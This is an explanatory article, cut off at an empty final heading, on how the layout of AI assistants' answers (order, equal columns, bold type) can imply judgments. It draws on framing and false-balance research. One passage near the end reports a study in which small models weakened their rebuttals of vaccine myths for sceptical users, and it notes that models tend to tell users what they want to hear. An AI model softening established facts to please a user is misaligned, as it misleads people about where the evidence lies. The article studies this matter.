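# How the formatting of AI assistants' answers conveys value judgments

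## What formatting is, and what it can say beyond the words

The formatting of a text is its visual arrangement, including its paragraph breaks, headings, bold words, and whether facts appear in prose or a table. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use a good deal of formatting, and people often ask them what to do or believe. Readers can infer a judgment from the formatting of those answers alone. Two columns of equal length may make two sides look equally strong, and the side that comes first or runs longer may look like the one the assistant prefers.

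### How an answer gets its layout

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests written in everyday language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text a small piece at a time. The company behind the assistant then trains the model further to behave as it intends, and some companies publish a description of that intended behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and conduct, and Anthropic also uses it to train Claude. OpenAI's counterpart for ChatGPT is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

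The model produces a string of characters with no layout. The layout comes from Markdown, the plain-text marks that chat interfaces display as headings, lists, bold text and tables. According to CommonMark, a project that gives the format an exact specification, John Gruber developed Markdown in 2004 with Aaron Swartz and based it on conventions people already used in email and Usenet posts. A number sign and a space at the start of a line make a heading. A hyphen makes a bullet point, and a pair of asterisks on either side of a phrase makes it bold. Software then converts the marks into HTML, the language of web pages, and the app displays the result. Later versions of Markdown added tables, which were not in the basic syntax (MacFarlane, 2016, *CommonMark Spec*).

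The model generates the asterisks that mark bold text in the same stream as its words. The same process determines both the wording of a phrase and whether it is bold, and no designer reviews the page before the reader sees it.

That process yields a lot of formatting even when nobody asks for any. In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) removed every request about format from 910 questions, put them to ten models, and checked the 9,100 answers against a catalogue of 66 features. They counted 91,332 instances, or about ten different features per answer, with averages ranging from roughly eight for Claude Opus 4.6 to nearly thirteen for one of the Qwen models. But besides bullets and bold type, the catalogue includes giving examples, making recommendations and explaining causes, so an answer could have several features without any Markdown.

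### Form

Form means everything about an answer except the claims it makes: order, grouping, length, headings, lists, emphasis and tables. Markdown supplies only some of these. Even in a single plain paragraph, some points come before others, and some get more words.

Several of these features matter because they let a reader compare the sides. An answer is symmetrical when each side has the same number of points, at about the same length, under the same kind of heading. Order determines what the reader sees first and last. Space is the number of words a side gets, and a point can take up more words without adding content.

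The other formatting devices act on single items or small groups. A heading groups several points under one name, so a reader who has seen the heading "Risks" expects each point below it to be a risk. Emphasis, which in chat is mostly bold type, makes a phrase stand out from the text around it. A list splits prose into separate items and gives them all the same rank, even when one is trivial and another decisive. A table also lines the items up in rows and columns, so that each has a neighbour to the side as well as one below.

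Psychologists who study reading call devices like headings and bold type signals, and they have shown that a signal can carry information that its words do not. *Communicating headings and preview sentences in text and speech* reports experiments on how well people could outline a text. People did well with printed headings but poorly when text-to-speech software read the text aloud, because the software left out information that the headings conveyed visually. In a second experiment, adding that information to the speech raised performance to about the level of print. The missing information was about the text's structure, however, and seeing where a section begins does not tell a reader which option is better.

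Companies that build assistants expect formatting to affect more than structure. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for that model in the company's own apps, tell Claude never to use bullet points when declining a task, since the additional care "helps soften the blow". They also keep formatting out of friendly or emotional conversations because it "lends a more formal and professional tone". A refusal could use the same words with or without bullets, so Anthropic evidently thinks people read something into the bullets, though the instructions cite no test of this belief.

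### How a judgment gets into an answer

An implicit value judgment is a ranking, an endorsement or a claim of equal merit that a reader can infer from an answer even though no sentence states it. Even a layout that the model produced by default can imply one without anyone intending it.

Value judgments are easiest to spot when an answer states them outright, as in "adoption is better". An answer can also lean by selection, if it mentions the drawbacks of only one option, or by form, if it includes every point but arranges them in a way that favours one side. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces a definition of framing by the communication scholar Robert Entman that combines selection and form. Under this definition, framing a subject means selecting some aspects of it and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its causes, its morality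 or its remedy.

In practice, an answer's statements, omissions and layout can all convey the same judgment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes sample answers to the question of whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. The sample that OpenAI marks as a violation says that people often consider adoption the better choice, then gives three reasons to adopt in a bulleted list with a label on each. It omits everything that favours breeders, and the list presents the case for adoption tidily. A reader who concluded that the assistant prefers shelters could have got that impression from the statement, the omission or the layout, and there is no way to tell which. OpenAI comments on the sample's moralistic tone but not on its layout.

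The approved sample gives each option a paragraph, with advantages and drawbacks, and then describes the sort of owner each might suit. Adoption still comes first, and the breeder paragraph is longer, at 45 words to 36. These differences probably don't matter much, but one option has to come first, and every answer has some form.

Elsewhere OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer people through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", which covers both routes. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) distinguish the two. An answer can raise both sides of a contested question and get its facts right, they point out, yet still favour one side through how much space it gives each argument, where it places it or how firmly it asserts it. They call this distribution of emphasis argument salience. The concept is broader than form because it also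 involves content. An answer that brings up an argument only to dismiss it also claims that the argument fails, and an argument given more space usually contains more detail.

Isolating the effect of form therefore requires a fixed-content comparison, in which two answers make the same claims and differ only in form. Researchers randomly assign each reader one of the two versions. If the two groups then disagree about which option the answer favours, the difference in form must be responsible.

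*Format as a Prior* (2025) tests language models as readers, using matched pairs that present the same factual entries in running text and in structured layouts. The models favoured tables most, then knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), and infoboxes (the summary panels on encyclopedia pages) least. This result doesn't directly apply to people. It does show that the design can reveal preferences between formats, but the paper describes the content of the structured versions as "nearly identical", so small differences in content may also have affected the results.

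It is hard to change how a text is presented while keeping its content exactly the same. "The job is secure, but the pay is low" and "the pay is low, but the job is secure" contain the same two facts, yet most people would hear the first as a complaint and the second as a defence. Part of the difference comes from the order and part from the word "but", which arguably adds a small claim about which fact outweighs the other. Researchers who want to hold content fixed therefore have to control the connecting words as carefully as the facts.

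### Contested and settled questions

Whether an even-handed layout is fair depends on whether the question is settled or contested. A question is settled if it is factual and the evidence clearly favours one answer. It is contested if informed people disagree on it, usually because their values differ.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction between settled and contested questions. It wants the assistant to emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support when asked "Is the Earth flat?". For "Should euthanasia be legal?", the assistant should generally present laws, social norms and differing cultural views without taking a stance. OpenAI treats some moral questions as settled too, and wants the assistant to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It also wants a plain yes to "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?". It counts a reply about many differing perspectives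 as a violation, and calls this kind of hedging "false neutrality".

Two equal columns on euthanasia can be an accurate picture of a real disagreement. The same two columns on the shape of the Earth would be false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one, and this could happen even if every sentence in both columns were true. (It is true, after all, that the horizon looks level.)

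OpenAI's general rule is that each view should get attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support. The two can conflict, since many popular beliefs have little evidence behind them. On a question of values, there may be no evidence to weigh, which leaves only acceptance, and then much depends on whose acceptance counts. Many questions also have both a settled part and a contested part. Whether to tax the wealthy more, another of OpenAI's samples, depends partly on how much money the tax would raise and partly on what people think is fair. Equal space might suit the argument over fairness but misrepresent the evidence on revenue.

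### One question, two layouts

Suppose a person asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city, and the answer has to include six considerations, all of them true. Three favour moving: the new job pays more, it offers a better chance of promotion, and a close friend lives in the new city. The other three favour staying: the person's parents live nearby, the present job is secure, and moving would cost about a month's pay.

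This is a small-scale contested question. Two sensible people could agree on all six facts and still choose differently, because one cares more about promotion and the other about seeing family on Sundays.

The assistant could put its answer in equal columns:

| Reasons to move | Reasons to stay |
|---|---|
| The new job pays more. | Your parents live near your present home. |
| The new job offers a better chance of promotion. | Your present job is secure. |
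| A close friend lives in the new city. | Moving would cost about a month's pay. |

Or it could write a paragraph that opens and closes with reasons to move:

> One reason to move is that the new job pays more. Another is that it offers a better chance of promotion. Reasons to stay are that your parents live near your present home, that your present job is secure, and that moving would cost about a month's pay. A further reason to move is that a close friend lives in the new city.

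Both versions contain the six considerations and assign each to the same side. Neither contains a recommendation, or a "but".

A reader of the columns might infer that the assistant regards the decision as a toss-up, since each side has three reasons. The rows might also suggest unintended trade-offs, such as higher pay against living near one's parents, only because those entries sit side by side. A reader of the paragraph might infer that the assistant leans towards moving, since the paragraph begins and ends with reasons to move and gives each of them its own sentence, while the reasons to stay share one.

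These are hypotheses, and the opposite guesses are also reasonable. The friend, mentioned at the end of the paragraph, could look like an afterthought and weaken the case for moving. People who use assistants every day may have seen so many two-column answers that they assume the columns are standard formatting and infer nothing from them. And someone who has already decided to stay near their parents may not care how the answer is laid out.

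A test would have to measure separately which option readers think the assistant favours and which option they choose themselves. The first is a matter of information leakage, or what a listener can learn from a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions. A reader might notice that the paragraph leans towards moving and still decide to stay, or be swayed towards moving without noticing the lean. The two versions above also differ in order, grouping, space and layout at once, so comparing them could not show which of these caused any difference in readers' responses. That would require changing them one at a time.

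## How readers infer a judgment from the choice of form

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have run experiments comparing equivalent descriptions of the same facts. These experiments are the main reason to expect that readers infer a judgment from an answer's form, although nearly all varied the wording rather than the layout.

### Two descriptions of the same facts

The best-known experiment appears in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 participants, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read about the same programmes, described by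 how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of that group chose the gamble.

Psychologists call this a framing effect, meaning that people respond differently to equivalent descriptions of the same thing. It can survive even when people see both versions. In an experiment that McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, each participant read both in turn. The certain programme won 71% of choices in the version about lives saved and 55% in the version about deaths. (These figures cover only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a rather hard comprehension question.)

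A simpler kind of experiment describes one attribute of one object in two ways. Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, asked consumers to rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". They rated the "lean" beef more favourably, though the gap shrank once they had tasted the meat. Levin and Lauriola, in *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences*, recall an earlier study in which people valued "80% lean" beef at 8 cents a pound more than "20% fat" beef.

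### What a speaker's choice gives away

Tversky and Kahneman considered these responses irrational, because equivalent descriptions ought to lead to the same decision. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, objected that "equivalent" can mean two things. Descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are informationally equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chooses. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent, but not informationally equivalent if people tend to say "25% fat" when they think the beef is fatty.

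Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that an experimenter cannot give participants a fact without describing it in some way. Participants who are told that beef is 25% fat know that somebody described it that way, which is a different fact from somebody having described it as 75% lean. Speakers don't choose their descriptions at random, so the choice is evidence about what they believe, an effect called information leakage.

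To test the part of the argument about speakers, Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a die six times and describe the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that both groups got similar results. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of the people with a mostly white die described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those with a mostly black die. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more times than they would have expected.

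To test listeners, the experimenters gave participants one full glass of water and one empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started out full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants had not realised what the experiment was about, so people can pick up information from a speaker's wording without noticing.

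The way someone describes a thing can also reveal approval. In another experiment, participants read about a research team before reporting its record to a supervisor. Some read about a brilliant team and others about a hopeless one, but both teams had the same success rate. Participants were much more likely to report the success rate rather than the failure rate if they had read about the brilliant team. Such choices also affect readers. In a 1989 study that McKenzie and colleagues recount, people playing research supervisors tended to give a team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. A positive description therefore works as an implicit recommendation, which is advice that readers infer from how options are described or arranged.

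*The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) tests whether the inference itself changes people's judgments, which the findings above leave open. In one experiment, one group read a framed description and stated what they took to be normal for the thing described. A second group received those inferences together with a full description that favoured neither frame, and their judgments still differed in the direction that framing usually produces. The inferences were therefore enough to produce a framing effect, although ordinary framing effects may have other causes. In a further experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball were less affected than others by the framing of a player's record, but no less affected by the framing of a medical treatment. That makes sense if people rely on the wording mainly when they don't know what is normal.

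### Defaults, position and the rules of conversation

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Changing the default doesn't change how any option is described, so defaults are more like layout than the beef labels are. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) reported four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that people keep defaults partly because a default can reveal the views of the policymakers who chose it. People who believe that others ought to donate their organs are more likely to make donation the default, and people who see that default are more likely to infer that the policymakers favour donation. People also keep defaults for other reasons, such as the effort of switching.

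*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a later replication with 602 Americans, added a condition with no default. Participants still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes, and a default of not enrolling looked closer to no default than a default of enrolling did. If layout works similarly, a plain paragraph may not be a neutral baseline for comparing bullets or columns, because readers could infer something from its plainness too.

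"Logic and Conversation", a 1975 essay by the philosopher Paul Grice, gives a general account of such inferences. Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is trying to cooperate and is therefore following certain maxims. This assumption leads them to add to a remark's literal meaning, and these added meanings are called implicatures. The maxim of quantity is to say as much as the purpose requires and no more, so three sentences about one drawback suggest that it deserves three sentences. The maxim of manner is to be clear, brief and orderly. An orderly story follows the order of events, so "they married and had a child" suggests that the wedding came first.

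A reader who expects a list of reasons to be orderly, as the maxim of manner requires, could assume that the most important comes first. But alphabetical order would also satisfy the maxim, as would giving all the reasons for before any of the reasons against, so the reader can't tell from the maxim alone which order the writer used. *On glasses half full or half empty* applies similar reasoning to framing effects, tracing them to what a description presupposes and what listeners normally infer from it.

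The order of two items can imply a judgment when grammar gives each position a role. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a short report containing sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", or the same sentences with the two groups swapped. Both versions state that the groups are equal, but the group that comes second serves as the standard. They then asked participants which group was naturally more skilled, and which part of the report had most influenced their answer. Among people who did not mention the comparison sentences, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51% and 29%. People who did better on a separate test of understanding such implied meanings were also more likely to choose the group that served as the standard. Of the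 wording experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the order, though a bulleted list, unlike "just as well as", doesn't give each position a role.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Take the job in another city again, and suppose a reader starts with even odds that the assistant favours moving. An assistant that favours moving lists the reasons to move first 80% of the time. One that does not favour moving does so 40% of the time. The reader opens the answer and finds the reasons to move at the top. The probability that the assistant favours moving is now:

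(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

In a hypothetical group of 100 assistants, 50 favour moving, and 40 of those put moving first in their answers. Of the other 50, 20 also put it first. Assistants that favour moving therefore give 40 of the 60 answers that open with moving, but only 10 of the 40 that open with staying. A reader who sees staying first should lower the probability that the assistant favours moving to a quarter.

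The result depends on the difference between the two rates. If the assistant always lists the reasons to move first, the probability stays at one half, and any inference from the order is mistaken.

| How the assistant orders the reasons | Moving first, if it favours moving | Moving first, if it does not | Probability that it favours moving, after moving comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its view, some of the time | 80% | 40% | 67% |
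| Always moving first | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reader thinks the top two rows equally likely | 90% | 70% | 56% |

The bottom row is probably closest to a real reader's position. Nobody outside the company knows how often a given assistant puts its preferred option first, so readers have to guess, perhaps from experience with people. If a reader assumes rates of 80% and 40% but the assistant has a fixed habit, the reader ends up at two thirds and should have stayed at one half. Training can produce such habits. Likewise, if an assistant answers every question about a decision with two equal columns, the columns are no evidence that it thinks this decision is close.

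Readers who correctly infer what an assistant favours may still not have a good reason to follow its preference. McKenzie and colleagues asked people about a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Slightly more than half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of wording influence the decision. A doctor is likely to know how the treatment compares with others, but an assistant is much less likely to know how much a user would miss something personal, such as Sunday lunch with their parents.

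### The rival explanation

Form might also change a decision without the reader inferring anything about the writer, possibly because words call up associations. Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, found that people had more favourable associations with buying ground beef when its description gave the percentage of lean rather than fat. Levin suggested that these associations explain the effect on judgments.

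Another possible explanation is attention. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018) presents experimental evidence that attention contributes to framing effects, alongside associations. Explicitly shifting people's attention eliminated the effect, while a subtler shift reduced it only moderately.

Memory may also affect the judgment. According to query theory, people reach a judgment by asking themselves a series of questions, and answering the early ones makes it harder to recall answers to the later ones. *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* applies the theory to a fee labeled a "tax" for some participants, which highlights its cost, and an "offset" for others, which highlights the benefit it pays for. It predicts that more people will choose the costlier product when the fee is labeled an offset. Ease of reading could have a similar effect if a short bullet point is easier to take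 in than a long sentence and therefore seems more convincing.

In the job example, a reader who sees the higher salary first may start imagining how to spend it, and may still remember it best an hour later. Both can happen without the reader believing anything about what the assistant favours.

Robert Entman's definition of framing as selection and salience is compatible with both explanations. He defines salience as making information more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Bold type can catch the reader's eye, and it can also suggest that the writer considers the phrase important. Both could happen in the same reader, and an ordinary comparison of the same content in different formats would measure only their combined effect.

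### When readers know that the format is random

The two explanations lead to different predictions for readers who know that the format was picked at random. If form works by inference, its effect should disappear, as in the third row of the table. If it works by attention, memory or ease of reading, the effect should remain, because a phrase bolded at random is just as visible as one bolded on purpose.

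Leong tested this with wording by asking 439 students to imagine recruiting for a basketball team. They read that a player had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some were told that a fellow recruiter had chosen the phrasing, and others that a computer had picked it at random. Students valued the player more in the "made" version, and the effect was no smaller when the computer chose the wording. In another study, a friend described ground beef from a torn label on which only one of the two descriptions was legible. The effect was again no smaller, even though the friend had little choice of wording.

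These results seem to support the attention explanation, but Leong's explanation is that people draw the inference automatically and cannot combine it with their knowledge that the choice was random. Sher and McKenzie had compared this kind of inference to reading faces. A slight upward curl of the mouth may make a woman look happy even to someone who knows that a nervous disorder causes it. Leong's explanation is plausible, but it weakens the test, because an automatic inference would produce the same result as attention. The basketball study therefore counts mainly against the idea that readers consciously work out why someone chose a phrase.

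Changing the speaker's motives gave a different result. Leong put 146 students into pairs. One student in each pair saw two cups of water and described one of them as full or empty to some degree, and the other guessed whether it was fuller than the other cup, which was hidden. When both students earned a point for a correct guess, the guessers answered "fuller" 76% of the time after a "full" description and 33% of the time after an "empty" one. When the describer instead earned a point for a wrong guess, the figures were 51% and 50%. The guessers had stopped relying on the wording. But by then they had also completed a whole round of practice with feedback after every guess, and they were judging a fact about cups rather than how good something was.

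Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, found a similar split in six experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect weakened consistently when speaker and listener were in competition, but only some of the time when the speaker had less freedom to choose a frame. Leong describes a comparable result for defaults in a game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald. Players accepted the default 90% of the time if they shared interests with the person who set it, and 58% of the time if their interests conflicted.

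Attention and inference probably both contribute. Attention alone does not easily explain why competition matters, since competition leaves the words just as visible, and inference alone does not easily explain the result with the random computer, unless readers make the inference automatically. If the results for wording also hold for layout, telling readers that an assistant's formatting is automatic might do little to change their impression.

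### From wording to layout

Framing by wording changes how a text describes a fact, while framing by layout changes only how the descriptions are arranged. The Bayesian argument applies equally to both, because it requires only that the writer's choice vary with the writer's view. The experimental results are harder to transfer from one to the other.

Associations should matter less for layout than for wording, at least when the words stay the same, because a bullet point isn't pleasant or unpleasant in the way that "lean" and "fat" are. The wording experiments also tend to state only half of the outcome. In the disease problem, the certain programme saves 200 people, and the reader has to work out that the other 400 die. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Anton Kühberger that stated both halves, and the framing effect disappeared. Both layouts of the job answer already state all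 six considerations, so the reader has less to infer.

The evidence about writers is also incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues argue that to explain an effect by information leakage, researchers have to show that the conditions that lead speakers to choose a frame also justify how listeners respond to it. They don't think anyone has shown this for the disease problem, though some results are suggestive. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, 81% of people who preferred the certain programme described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. For layout, researchers would need to test whether an assistant puts an option first more often when it favours that option, and whether readers interpret the order that way.

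Readers may not all interpret an item's place in a list the same way. Leong repeated the cooperative cup game with 49 new pairs and asked the guessers whether the hidden cup, rather than the described one, was fuller. Pairs now used the usual code and the opposite one, in which "full" meant the emptier cup, 40% of the time each. If the meaning of "full" can depend that much on how the question is worded, the meaning of a place in a list could easily vary too.

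Defaults are the closest precedent for layout, since making an option the default can suggest that it is recommended without changing its description. Unlike the first position on a list, though, a default also determines what happens to someone who does nothing.

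## Symmetric lists of pros and cons

Lists of pros and cons that are the same length leave the reader to decide which side is stronger, but the equal length can suggest that the sides are equally strong. In the job example, listing three reasons to move and three to stay can give this impression.

A reader might count the points on each side and treat three against three as a draw, or the longer list as the winner. This assumes that every point is worth about the same, which a list encourages by giving all its items the same rank. A reader might also infer how the writer sees the decision. A friend who was sure that moving was right would probably not work out three reasons to stay, so a friend who offers three reasons on each side seems to find the decision hard.

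That second inference is risky with an assistant, because a request for pros and cons calls for both. Someone who asks for the pros and cons of wearing a seat belt will probably get some cons, such as creased shirts, but that doesn't mean the two sides are closely balanced.

A reader who takes matched columns of pros and cons to mean that the decision is close may well be right if the question is contested, but is mistaken if it is settled. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on this mistake, mostly with news coverage in mind. Their participants read articles or comments from experts rather than chat answers, so the results are evidence about giving two sides equal treatment more than about lists.

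### Giving both sides of a settled question

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Another gave only the claims for the link, a third gave only the claims against it, and the fourth covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

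*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports a similar effect for climate change. Coverage that gave contrarians an equal voice with climate scientists lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus, especially among supporters of free markets. There are signs of this effect outside the laboratory too. The Open University's *MMR and the media* describes survey research on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, in which the media's attempt at balance misled the public into thinking the evidence was equal on both sides. A survey cannot show that the coverage caused this belief, though the experiments make it plausible.

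None of these studies kept the content the same across the versions it compared. Dixon and Clarke's balanced article included claims that vaccines cause autism, while the article that presented only the case against a link did not. Readers of the balanced article may have become less certain because of those claims, not because the article treated both sides equally.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, came closer to isolating the effect of balance by giving every participant the full count of expert opinion. In the first set of experiments, people estimated the overall review scores, from 0 to 100, of ten unnamed films. Critics had largely praised five of them and been lukewarm or divided about the rest. Everyone saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed and negative. Some also saw an excerpt from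 the most positive review and one from the most negative, each identified as such.

People who saw the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones, even though the excerpts came from reviews that the table already counted and so should have made no difference. The effect was modest, with a gap between the two groups of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in three versions of the experiment. The gap was largest in the version that made participants rate each excerpt, which ensured that they read it. In that version, people who saw the opposing excerpts gave the good films an average estimate of 84.0, compared with 88.9 from people who saw only the table. Both groups gave the mediocre films about 54.

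Koehler's second experiment covered topics more like those people ask assistants about. It used four statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. The panel largely agreed on two of them. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two, including whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw one statement with its percentages. Some also saw a comment from one economist on each side.

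Adding the two comments considerably reduced the agreement people perceived on the high-consensus statements, but had little effect on the divided ones. It also made people less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. But when participants predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree, which they could work out almost directly from the percentages, the comments made no statistically significant difference to how well they told the two kinds of statement apart.

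The order of the balanced comments mattered only a little. People were more supportive of using expert opinion as a guide to policy when the economist who agreed with the statement came first (3.25 on a five-point scale, against 2.87 otherwise). The order didn't affect how much agreement they perceived.

Koehler's comparison does not hold content fixed either, because the comments contain arguments that the percentages lack. It is still the best evidence here that equal treatment misleads people, because the participants were asked how far the experts agreed and already had the exact figures.

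### Adding a statement of where the evidence lies

If balance misleads people about a settled question, an obvious remedy is to keep both sides and add a sentence saying which side the evidence supports. Journalism researchers call this weight-of-evidence reporting. The writer finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and reports that, without having to decide what is true.

In *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested the remedy in three experiments on climate change. Contrarian claims lowered people's estimates of the expert consensus, even when presented with a statement of the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and estimates moved towards the consensus. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change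 Reporting* (2021), an account of the same research, more cautiously describes the effects of the contrarian claims as weaker, not absent, after such a statement.

Other results are less encouraging. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) concludes that showing readers how expert opinion is divided can remove some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims produce. In Koehler's experiments, everyone saw the table, which stated the weight of evidence precisely, but the opposing comments still affected their judgments. Koehler did not include a group that saw the comments without the table, so the experiments can't show how much worse the distortion would have been without it.

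Overall, such statements usually help but don't reliably undo the effect completely. It is not clear why they worked better for Imundo and Rapp than for Koehler. One difference is that Koehler's participants saw a row of percentages and had to draw the conclusion themselves, whereas Imundo and Rapp explicitly emphasised the consensus. Their statement also came after the arguments, but timing is a less likely explanation, because Koehler tried the table both before and after the comments and found no difference in perceived agreement. Presentation may also matter. Koehler cites a 2015 experiment on vaccines and autism in which figures on expert opinion did more to protect readers' own beliefs when shown with a photograph of one or more scientists.

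Giving the better-supported side more speakers may not be enough. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) examined public discussions in which advocates of the science outnumbered a science denier. It found no evidence that outnumbering the denier reduced the damage the denier did. Warning the audience beforehand about the false-balance effect did reduce the damage, at least among university students.

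The sentence that worked for Imundo and Rapp would change more than the format of an assistant's answer. Writing "nearly all climate scientists reject the claims in the right-hand column" adds a claim and replaces an implicit judgment with an explicit one.

### Why two categories might pull judgments towards the middle

Koehler suggests several possible causes without testing them directly. One is partition dependence, the tendency of people's probability judgments to drift towards an even split across the categories in front of them. Here Koehler builds on work by Craig Fox and others, including a 2005 paper by Fox and Robert Clemen. People who see two categories lean towards a half for each, or a third if they see three. They adjust for the evidence, but not far enough.

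A weighted average captures the idea:

judged probability = w(1/n) + (1 − w)p

Here n is the number of categories and p is the probability that the person would assign from the evidence alone. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person is pulled towards an even split. At w = 0 the categories have no influence, and at w = 1 the person ignores the evidence.

Suppose an answer sets out the case for and against a claim in two columns, and the claim deserves a probability of 0.95. If w is 0.3, the judged probability is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815, so a reader who should be 95% sure ends up about 82% sure. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured w for a reader of an assistant's answer.

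With two columns and the same w, the formula gives:

| Probability on the evidence alone | Judged probability | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

The error is larger for more settled questions and zero when the evidence is evenly balanced. Koehler's economics experiment found roughly this pattern, since the opposing comments affected judgments of the statements with a strong consensus and barely affected the others. But any process that pushes judgments towards the middle would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that partition dependence is the cause.

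Applying the formula to lists of pros and cons is an extrapolation. The categories in the formula are possible outcomes, such as a claim being true or false, and a person's probabilities for them must add up to one. But the columns in the job example hold reasons, and a reader can find both sets strong. Many readers will also never form a probability.

Koehler proposed testing partition dependence by presenting expert comments in proportion to how common each opinion is, which should reduce the distortion. A similar experiment on outnumbering by Schmid and colleagues didn't support the idea, but it didn't refute it either, because an audience that hears several scientists and one denier may still sort them into two camps.

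Koehler also suggests that people find it hard to discount evidence even when they know how somebody selected it, which seems at least as relevant to assistants. In a 1980 experiment, people who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard generalised from him to other guards, although they knew that the researchers had picked him for his unusual cruelty. Similarly, users who ask for pros and cons know that the cons are there because they asked for them, but may still give them too much weight.

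### Whether assistants give false balance on settled science

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested a situation in which assistants might produce false balance, a conversation with a user who doubts the science. Language models are known to tell users what they seem to want to hear, so a model might present the scientific consensus to such a user as one view among several.

Cheon asked three small, openly available models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions were about established facts, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. The user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The models gave 135,000 answers in total.

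An automated judge scored each answer for false balance from 0 to 3, and the scores stayed near 0 however sceptical the user was. A four-point scale can miss small changes, so Cheon also measured how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present the matter as two-sided. When strong sceptics asked about climate change, Llama used phrases asserting the consensus about three times as often as it did with neutral users, and used two-sided phrases no more often. Qwen became somewhat more assertive, and Mistral hardly changed.

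Some results were less reassuring. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of mounting pressure about climate change, its statements of established facts also weakened, although its corrections of myths became firmer. A weaker rebuttal could leave a reader with a similar impression to false balance, though the two aren't the same.

The three models are much smaller than the leading assistants, and Cheon leaves open whether those would behave the same way. The test also left out the most obvious cause of false balance, a user's request for it. A model that maintains its position when a user dismisses climate change as overblown might still produce two tidy columns when asked for the arguments on both sides.

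### Equal paragraphs on contested questions

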